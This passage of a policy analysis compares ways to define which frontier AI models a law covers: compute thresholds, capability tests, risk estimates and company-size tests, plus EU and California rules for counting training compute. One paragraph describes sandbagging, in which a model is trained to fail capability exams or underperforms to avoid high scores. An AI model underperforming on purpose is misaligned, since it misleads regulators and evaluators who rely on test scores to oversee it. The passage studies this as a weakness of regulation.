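If compute misses capable models, the obvious alternative is to test what models can do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Congress had three bills that would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A 2025 expert report for California had also leaned towards testing capabilities. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, summarizes the report's advice as looking at a model's capabilities, who has access to it, where people use it and how it behaves when testers try to make it misbehave. Choosing between a FLOP cutoff and a qualitative test with several parts is Kaplow's choice between a rule and a standard. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn dislike FLOP cutoffs but worry that such a test would leave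 developers too unsure whether the law applies to them.

AI companies already set capability thresholds for themselves. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches specific capabilities with specific safety measures. Such a policy might require extra security once a model can give "substantial help" to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. This works well enough inside a company, where the staff who run the tests also decide what "substantial" means, but under a law the company and the regulator could argue about the meaning every time.

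California lawmakers considered a middle course in 2025. Amendments from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety plans and disclose when a model exceeded one. Lawmakers would not have had to choose a test, but companies would have set their own thresholds and could have chosen ones their models were unlikely to exceed.

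Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed voter initiative, tried to be more definite. A new state commission would define a "Frontier Capability Threshold" and publish its tests before applying them to any company. Until it did, a system would meet the threshold in any of three ways:

- training compute above 10^26 FLOP
- passing scores on professional exams in at least three of five fields (law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis)
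- the ability to work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human intervention

The exams appeal to drafters because they have fixed pass marks and well-known content. But they are an odd way to measure physical danger, because a model built only for hacking or virology could fail all five. Oldham also wanted to cover job losses, for which professional exams make more sense. The 48-hour test can miss the more capable model. If one model needs 50 hours for a job and a better one does it in five, only the slower model crosses the line on that job.

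Anyone writing such a test also has to decide how many attempts and how much help the model gets. Suppose the legal threshold is solving half the problems in a hacking test, and a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt. It will solve about 5% of the problems with one attempt at each, about 40% with ten and about 99% with a hundred. Better tools or extra training would also raise the score. A law that sets a threshold score therefore needs to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the budget as well. A regulator worried about determined attackers will want to allow many attempts and good tools, while a company hoping to stay below the threshold will want to stop testing early.

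Borderline scores would cause the same trouble as in the IQ cases. On a test of 100 problems, a model with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between 40 and 60, just by chance.

Tests also stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation. Another part of Oldham's initiative would have treated a 20% improvement on any of four benchmarks as a "capability expansion", which a company would generally have had to report. The four were MMLU, a test of general knowledge, HumanEval for programming, and MATH and GSM8K for mathematics. A model that already scores 84% can't improve by 20%, because that would take it past 100%. The leading models were above 84% on all four when Oldham submitted the text, so this trigger could not have applied to them until the commission named harder tests.

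Exams for people also assume that the candidate wants to pass. Under a capability threshold, a developer may prefer a low score, and could train its model to refuse exam questions or get them wrong. A model might also underperform without anyone intending it, if its training taught it to avoid high test scores. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". It makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that fails may still be able to do the task, while a model that passes can do it unless it has memorized the answers. Capability tests are therefore better suited to bringing models under a law than to exempting them.

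Timing is the most important problem with capability tests under California's criteria. Nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then the developer has spent the money to build it, its staff may be using it, and thieves may be trying to steal it. Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as a first filter for this reason.

Pretraining loss might give an earlier signal. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But he points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn to solve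 science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have different abilities. A regulator could also compare two companies' losses only if both measured them on the same text.

### Filter, trigger and justification

Koessler and colleagues would use each measure for a different purpose. Compute helps identify models that deserve a closer look, because developers know it early. Capability tests then determine whether a company has to add safety measures before it goes ahead. A risk threshold, which sets how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be, helps regulators or companies decide where to put the capability threshold.

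To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose a government will accept at most 0.02 additional successful biological attacks a year because of a model, or one every 50 years. If five groups a year attempt such an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.4 percentage points (0.02 ÷ 5). Researchers would then look for the test score at which a model starts to give that much help. If 50 groups a year try, the limit falls to 0.04 percentage points, and the threshold has to be much stricter.

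Nobody knows whether the right figure is five or 50. American aviation regulators can limit the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour, because engineers have long records of how aircraft parts fail. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable, and that a fixed limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to settle them. Even so, the exercise ties a capability cutoff to the amount of harm someone has decided to tolerate, which the efficiency gap's percentiles did not do.

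The compute threshold is the weak point in this division of labour. The rest depends on it to select the right models for testing, and McCandlish's disclosure is evidence that a cutoff of 10^26 no longer does so. Lawmakers could lower the cutoff, but that alone would also bring in smaller companies with weaker models, which is the main reason to measure company size as well.

### Measuring the company

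California already uses company size, but only as a second test after compute. Under the definitions on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a "large frontier developer" must have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A company with $5 billion in revenue but no such model is therefore not covered. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test, initially set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening small startups, and a later analysis by the same committee records the increase to $500 million.

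The law could instead make the company responsible for all its advanced work. Much of the danger in AI development depends on how well a company protects its systems from theft, what its staff do with unreleased models and how closely it watches automated research, rather than on any single finished model. 진 describes Anthropic's researchers using existing Claude models to run thousands of experiments in parallel as they develop the next ones, which takes a great deal of computing outside the final training run. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider how much AI is speeding up research, and not only the size of single runs. A company-based test is also more stable, since a developer would not have to work out its legal status again for every model.

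Revenue alone would be a poor test, however. It would cover a supermarket chain that had trained a small model to predict demand for bread, but miss a startup that had raised $2 billion and had nothing to sell yet. Oldham's initiative instead applied only to companies that met the capability threshold and at least two of six measures of scale, including valuation, capital raised, research spending and number of AI staff. This test is harder to evade than a single number, but also harder to apply, because private companies' valuations can be out of date and someone has to decide which employees count as AI staff.

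Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 is simpler. 진 reports that it would lower the compute cutoff to 10^25 for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research and development spending. The startup with $2 billion would qualify if it spent at least half of that on AI research and development within a year. The supermarket chain would not be covered because its model is too small. McCandlish expected the change to bring in more models from Anthropic than from most of its competitors, which makes the proposal look less self-serving.

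The proposal would still miss a company with $50 million in revenue and modest spending that trained a powerful model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This gap matters more for a law meant to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to learn more about AI risks before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. If small companies with efficient methods never have to report, lawmakers may not learn that the law should have covered them. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a recommendation that would reduce this problem by having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. A size or compute threshold would then matter only for any duties beyond the baseline.

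### How the options score

The table rates each option on California's three criteria and adds the main reason it might give a misleading picture of danger.

| Measure | Knowable before training? | Simple? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly | Fairly, once the counting rules are clear | Only with access to records | Misses efficient and distilled models |
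| Capability tests | No | No | Yes, with access to the model | Low scores may understate ability |
| Risk estimates | No | No | Hardly | Inputs are largely guesses |
| Company revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes | Yes, if the accounts are public or audited | Has little to do with any model |
| AI research spending | Mostly | Less so; needs a definition | Needs an audit | Misses cheap but capable models |
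| Company size plus a lower compute cutoff | Mostly | Fairly | Partly | Misses small, efficient developers |

On these criteria alone, revenue does best and capability testing does badly, although capability is much closer to what lawmakers care about. This is partly because the criteria suit a first filter, where it matters most to get answers early and cheaply. They are a poor guide to what a company must do once regulators have started looking at it.

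Company size with a lower compute cutoff seems the best of the six for the filter. It covers efficient models from large developers, and when it wrongly covers a weak model, the developer can afford the cost. Regulators could add a capability test that would cover a small company's model if it scored high enough, but a low score would not exempt a model that was otherwise covered. Each addition makes the law harder to apply, and small developers would lose some of the certainty that a plain compute cutoff gives them.

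## Choosing the value: how 10^25 and 10^26 were set and which models they catch

Lawmakers who regulate AI models by training compute have nearly all picked one of two thresholds, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Developers increased the compute used to train notable models four- to five-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the two thresholds is only about a year and a half of growth.

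### Where the two numbers came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought 10^26 into American policy. Developers had to report any model above that threshold to the federal government and share its safety test results. The threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. A second threshold, a thousand times lower, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order gave no reason for either figure. No model on the market had yet crossed 10^26, as the Center for Data Innovation notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model released that year, used about half as much compute, according to figures in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but by then legislators had started to copy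 the number.

EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023. The Commission explained at the time that this captured the most advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Gemini. Kumar and Manning's data contain four models above the threshold by the end of that year. The United States set its threshold within a few months of the EU's, but just above the leading models rather than just below them.

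California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an earlier version also covered models trained with less compute if their developers could expect them to match what a 10^26 model could do in 2024. That clause would have accounted for gains in efficiency, but legislators dropped it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the compute threshold but imposes lighter duties, the strictest of which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

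New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum of $100 million in compute costs, and also covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. The cost minimum probably mattered little at first, because training with 10^26 FLOP already cost more than $100 million. An H100, a common training chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of the maximum. At 40%, and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. But a cost minimum loosens a compute threshold as chips get cheaper, even if the law stays the same. If the rental price halved, a developer could buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP for under $100 million and stay outside the law.

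Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, both copy California's definition. In July 2026, House members introduced part of that proposal as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). South Korea's government also chose 10^26 in the decree implementing its AI Basic Act.

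| Law or proposal | Compute line (FLOP) | Other conditions | Apparent origin of the number | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No reason given; above every existing model | Rescinded |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Developer can rebut; Commission can designate other models | Leading models of 2023 | In force |
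| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Same as the executive order | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Strictest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 1047 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed (2025) | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million; distilled models covered | Same as earlier US texts | Amended |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (March 2026) | 10^26 | California's wording | Copied from California | Enacted |
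| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Matches California | Same as California | Enacted |
| South Korea's decree | 10^26 | Applies the AI Basic Act's safety duties | Same figure as the US laws | In force |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Matches California | Same as California | Draft |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion | Same figure as the EU | Proposal |

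### What a calibration would have looked like

None of the AI thresholds appears to rest on a study like the analysis of past elections used to set the efficiency gap's 8% cutoff. The Center for Data Innovation concludes that these definitions have no strong technical basis.

An equivalent study would test existing models for dangerous abilities and find the level of compute at which some chosen share of them, perhaps one in ten, shows those abilities. In 2023 researchers could have tried this around 10^25, though with only four models above that level. There were no models to test at 10^26, so the American threshold was a guess about the next generation.

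That was defensible in a reporting rule. A line just above the largest existing model is a sensible place to start if officials want early notice of something unprecedented, and Vermeule's argument for arbitrary choices under real uncertainty fits it well. But the same number is now used for a different purpose. By the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026, several models had crossed 10^26, and the line selected existing models for continuing duties. The Federal Communications Commission likewise kept its 30% cap on cable companies while replacing the reasons for it. A legislature that copies a threshold gains consistency with other laws, but no evidence for the number, because the first drafter had none.

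### Starting from what a regulator can handle

Erben and colleagues offer the most explicit method for setting the EU's threshold. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular level of ability, which can be reached with less compute each year. A regulator would decide how many models it needs to watch and can properly evaluate, then set the threshold so that about that many exceed it.

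The threshold also has to last until the next review. Suppose a regulator can evaluate 15 models, the fifteenth-largest was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the next review is six months away. Training compute grows four to five times a year, so it roughly doubles in six months, and the regulator would set the threshold near 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Regulators would then use evaluations to check the threshold. If models above it consistently turn out to pose little risk, the regulator should raise it. Erben and colleagues are much more reluctant to lower it when smaller models catch up, because that would also bring in many older models. They would rather use other legal powers in such cases. They advised the EU to move to 10^26 because 10^25 would cover too many models, including previous generations that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 by August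 2026 was extremely uncertain, with a range that reached about 2,000.

This method is practical, and the Commission could defend each step. But it has the same limitation as the efficiency gap's percentiles. It finds the largest models, whether or not any of them is dangerous, and a regulator with twice the staff would set a lower line even if the risks were identical. The advice to raise the line also suits the EU better than California, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model below 10^25, while SB 53 provides no way to cover a model below its threshold.

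### How many models are above each line

Kumar and Manning report that Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of models, estimated in April 2025 that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass 10^26.

Kumar and Manning forecast how these counts would grow. They assumed that the computation devoted to AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that in 2025 and 2026 40% of it would go to training released models, falling to 30% afterwards. They divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest accounted for roughly 90% of the total. The table gives the median forecasts from 1,000 simulations, with 90% intervals in brackets.

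| Threshold | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by year's end | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by year's end | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first column is a reasonable estimate of how many models exceed each threshold in late 2026, but it could easily be off. The database covers only notable models, which biases the medians downwards. Developers also rarely publish their compute, so outsiders may put some models on the wrong side of a threshold, as McCandlish's disclosure suggested. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

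In Kumar and Manning's forecast, a fixed threshold catches more models every year, while a threshold at one tenth of the largest training run catches about 15 new models a year throughout. That number stays steady largely because they assume that model sizes, relative to the largest, follow the same pattern in every future year. The historical record gives this some support. They found 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, with no steady rise. They also checked that their intervals contained the real counts for these years, although they had fitted the forecasting model to data that included them.

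The number of models a law covers may be quite different from these counts. The AI Act applies only to general-purpose models on the EU market, which excludes some in the database. But it could also cover a company that modifies someone else's model, even if the database doesn't list the modified version. For estimating burdens, the number of companies matters at least as much as the number of models, because one developer can release ten models above the threshold and use much of the same safety programme for all of them.

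### The dispute over 10^25

The proposal to combine a 10^25 threshold with a test of company size comes from the June 2026 framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language.

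David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, responded on X under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In a further response on November 30, he argued that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that smaller firms and independent developers would struggle with costs that large laboratories could absorb (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

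This would be a strong objection to a law that used 10^25 alone. But a startup with $80 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would not meet Anthropic's size test, however large its model, and an independent developer would fall far short of it. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, lists five companies that currently qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The list may be incomplete, since Amazon and Microsoft also train large models, but adding them would still leave out most of Silicon Valley.

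Sacks has a better point when he writes "eventually". At the prices assumed earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which any company with $500 million in revenue can afford. The compute line will therefore exclude fewer and fewer large companies, and the dollar amounts will mostly determine which companies are covered. A company with $100 million in AI revenue that doubles every year passes $500 million in a little over two years. Congress could respond by adjusting the amounts each year, as it did for merger notifications, or by raising them.

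His figure of 100 depends on the most capable models being the ones with the most training compute. McCandlish weakened that assumption by disclosing that some frontier models used less than ten times the compute of Anthropic's proposed line. Leading models at other companies may still have used 10^27. A line at 10^26 could then be far below one laboratory's best model and above another's, which is a good reason to lower it for companies that can afford to comply.

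A Huxiu article raises a different worry about competition, which is that established companies already have safety teams and evaluation procedures, while a newcomer that crosses the threshold must build them all at once. The two-part test only postpones that burden until the newcomer is large.

The federal proposal could also leave out some developers that state law covers. A company with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has some basic duties in California, because the state's revenue test applies only to the stricter duties. Under Anthropic's framework, the company would have no duties unless it spent more than $1 billion on research. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the leaked draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If Congress combined that provision with the framework's size test,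 this company would no longer be regulated as a frontier developer, even though the framework's compute threshold is lower. Covering every developer above 10^26 FLOP, and large ones above 10^25, would avoid the problem.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Safety advocates had objected mainly to how it treated state laws and how hard it would be to block a dangerous model. Cimino also agreed to reconsider the draft's "risk thresholds", which are amounts of harm, such as $1 billion in damage, rather than FLOP.

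### Counting errors with ten invented models

The following figures are invented. Suppose regulators give ten models the same hacking test and consider a model dangerous if it solves at least 50% of the tasks. "Large" developers are those that meet Anthropic's size condition.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tasks solved | Developer | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^27 | 82% | Large | Yes |
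| B | 7 × 10^26 | 71% | Large | Yes |
| C | 3 × 10^26 | 44% | Large | No |
| D | 1.5 × 10^26 | 38% | Small | No |
| E | 8 × 10^25 | 76% | Large | Yes |
| F | 5 × 10^25 | 31% | Large | No |
| G | 4 × 10^25 | 58% | Small | Yes |
| H | 2 × 10^25 | 22% | Small | No |
| I | 1.2 × 10^25 | 15% | Small | No |
| J | 6 × 10^24 | 54% | Large | Yes |

Model E has an unusually efficient design, and J is a small model distilled from A. A miss is a dangerous model that the rule leaves out, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it covers.

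| Rule | Models covered | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 9 | 1 (J) | 5 (C, D, F, H, I) |
| Above 10^26 | 4 | 3 (E, G, J) | 2 (C, D) |
| Above one tenth of the largest run (2 × 10^26) | 3 | 3 (E, G, J) | 1 (C) |
| Above 10^25, large developers only | 5 | 2 (G, J) | 2 (C, F) |

The best rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is less bad than a false alarm, the relative threshold is best. If it is one to three times as bad, the rule for large developers is best, and above three the plain 10^25 line is. The fixed line at 10^26 is never best here, but only because model D is harmless. A legislature that thinks one missed model could help someone cause a catastrophe will put the ratio far above three, provided that a false alarm means only some paperwork. If every covered model needs a months-long evaluation, five false alarms are expensive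 and take examiners away from the models that matter.

The result also depends on the pass mark. If regulators raise it to 60%, G and J no longer count as dangerous, and the rule for large developers misses no dangerous models. Even when drafters debate the FLOP threshold at length, most of the errors can come from a pass mark that nobody examined closely.

If someone trains a model with 10^28 FLOP next year, the relative threshold will rise to 10^27 and the law will no longer cover B, although B will be as good at hacking as before. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between fixed and relative lines depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its distance to the frontier. Hacking tools become less dangerous when defenders have better ones, which favours a relative line. Help with making a biological virus probably stays dangerous for longer.

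A real version of this exercise would need confidential compute figures from the developers of far more than ten models, but it would still cost much less than the regulation it informs.

### What courts ask of a number

American judges demand little evidence for a line that a legislature sets by statute, and California, New York and Illinois all set their compute thresholds this way. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a cable regulation case, the Supreme Court accepted that rational speculation can support such a line under ordinary equal-protection review. A developer might have a better chance arguing that the disclosure duties violate its freedom of speech, since judges may then examine more closely whether the law covers the right companies.

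*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) requires agencies to examine the relevant data and connect their findings to their choice. Once an agency has done so, its numbers need only fall within a zone of reasonableness, as the D.C. Circuit held in *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001). In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the limits of scientific knowledge. These two cases would each help an agency that had to choose between 10^25 and 10^26, but they would not excuse it for ignoring distillation, just as technical difficulty did not excuse the FCC for leaving out satellite television in *Comcast*.

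Congress can also let an agency decide how much is too much, the question on which the efficiency gap failed in federal court. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), a lower court had faulted the Clean Air Act because it lacked a criterion for how much pollution was too much. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the agency could work out the number. The justices in *Rucho* had no comparable instruction about electoral maps. A federal AI law could give an agency such an instruction by naming the harm it is meant to prevent.

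The EU's courts similarly defer to lawmakers but still review their choices. They overturn a legislative choice on a complex technical matter only if it is manifestly inappropriate. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld numerical limits on a metallic fuel additive although scientists were still unsure how harmful it was. The courts also don't require lawmakers to give a separate reason for every technical detail. That helps the AI Act, because Recital 111 explains why lawmakers used compute but not why they chose 10^25.

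However, the institutions must be able to show that they considered the relevant facts. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court annulled a new system of cotton subsidies that kept 35% of the aid tied to growing cotton. The study behind the figure had left out some labour costs, and nobody had examined the effect on cotton-processing factories. The Commission would face the same kind of scrutiny if it changed the AI Act's threshold, and a developer could challenge the change after the Commission applied it.

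An agency that expects a challenge should therefore record what harm the threshold addresses and whether it is meant to give early warning or to cover every model with a certain ability. The agency should list the models it knew about, with their compute and test results, and count the misses and false alarms at several possible thresholds. It should explain how it will deal with efficient and distilled models, even if only by pointing to another provision. It should also estimate how many companies the rule will cover and what compliance will cost the smallest of them.

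If the evidence still supports any threshold from 7 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, the agency can say so and explain that it picked 10^26 because developers already track that figure for other laws. A court can accept that explanation more easily than a formula whose inputs happen to produce the number already in use.

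## Measuring a model against the line, and preventing avoidance

Once lawmakers have set a threshold, someone has to determine whether a model exceeds it. Developers can only estimate a model's training compute, from either the chips they used or the model's design.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

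Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100 chips for 28 days (2.42 million seconds). If each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, the total is about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The second method needs only two facts about the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to then adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters on 8 × 10^12 tokens therefore takes about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

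Both estimates are just under the EU's line of 10^25, and small changes would put them over it. If the chips had averaged 42% utilisation instead of 40%, the first estimate would be 1.02 × 10^25. The second formula leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from this formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The same proportional correction would raise the second estimate to 1.03 × 10^25.

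Wrong inputs cause bigger errors. In a "mixture of experts" model, the formula should include only the parameters active for each token, so a developer that entered all of them could overstate the total compute several times over. A chip's peak speed roughly doubles each time the developer halves the number of bits per value, so a developer using the hardware method has to enter the peak speed for the format it actually used.

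Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the hardware method gave 1.34 × 10^25 for the example, the mean would be 1.13 × 10^25 and the model would be over the line.

### A model within the margin of error

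The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not require both estimates. A developer may use any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. For an estimate of 9.6 × 10^24, that means a range from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25. A model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could therefore be on either side of the line.

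The Commission gives no special rule for these cases. A developer whose estimate reaches 10^25 must notify it, while a developer whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring its compute during training and afterwards. The 30% margin describes how accurate the estimate has to be, and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. But read literally, the wording would let a developer whose best estimate was 1.2 × 10^25 report 9.6 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold, because the difference is only 25% of the reported figure. Requiring developers to report their most likely value, and to state the range separately, would fix this.

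The law could use the margin differently before and after training. Before training, a developer should notify the regulator if the top of its estimated range reaches the threshold, which with a 30% margin means any estimate from 7.7 × 10^24 upwards. Notifying takes little effort and missing a model might do serious harm, so doubt should count in favour of notice, much as the Supreme Court gave prisoners the benefit of the error in IQ scores in *Hall v. Florida*. This would still leave a sharp cutoff at 7.7 × 10^24, but only notification would depend on it. After training, the developer knows how many chips and tokens it used, so it can calculate the total more accurately, and that figure should determine whether the heavier duties apply. To fine a company for failing to notify, the regulator should have to prove that the total was above 10^25.

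### Which computation counts

The developer in the example can use only 4 × 10^23 FLOP for further training before reaching the line, about 4% of what it has already used. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% of the compute of its main run, and a round of that relative size would keep the example model below the line. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used around 20% of the total compute for its R1 model after the main run. The same share would bring the example model's total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the line.

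The EU and California both count such training, but the Commission has settled many more of the details. As a general principle, it counts all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. In SB 53, the California Legislature counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", and leaves the rest to interpretation.

| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
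|---|---|---|
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Making synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including rejected samples | No specific rule |
| Making synthetic data that is public | Does not count | No specific rule |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | Do not count | No specific rule |
| Training the parts of a merged model | Counts | No specific rule |
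| Training the teacher of a distilled model | Does not count | No specific rule |
| Safety testing | Does not count | No specific rule |
| Margin of error | 30% | None stated |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the computation behind all 100, because the developer needed them to find the ten. It does not count the computation for an experiment whose data the developer discards entirely. It also exempts public data, since nobody can reliably tell synthetic text on the internet from other text.

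Under that exemption, a developer could lower a model's compute count by publishing its synthetic data. Suppose it uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^24 to make private synthetic data. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the line, but publishing the data would reduce the count to 8 × 10^24 without changing the model. Most companies would probably not give competitors valuable data to get under the line. A drafter could still close the gap by counting the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data, whether or not it later publishes the data.

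When a model is trained by reinforcement learning, its measured compute can depend heavily on whether the law counts the operations used to generate the attempts it learns from. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11, so counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the operations. Language models now also learn from their own attempts at problems, so a law should state that generating the attempts counts. The Commission's general principle covers this, and California's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning probably does too.

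Merging models creates the opposite risk of counting the same compute twice. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains two copies of it with another 2.5 × 10^24 each, and averages their parameters. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting it with each copy would give 1.7 × 10^25. The Commission includes the compute used to train the merged parameters but does not say how to treat a shared base. Counting it once seems right because the developer trained it once.

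For a mixture of experts built from existing models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the compute used to train the largest one. A mixture of ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They concede that a developer could hide computation this way. The Commission's rule is stricter because it also counts the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model.

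### Modifying another company's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The obligations for ordinary models then apply only to its modification. If the original was above the systemic-risk threshold, the law presumes that the modified version has high-impact capabilities too.

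The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's compute because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computation than training a small one. But companies often don't know how much compute the original took. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. If the original was trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows the figure can use 3 × 10^25 before it becomes responsible. If the developer keeps the figure secret, a company that can't estimate it can use only 3.3 × 10^24, about a ninth as much.

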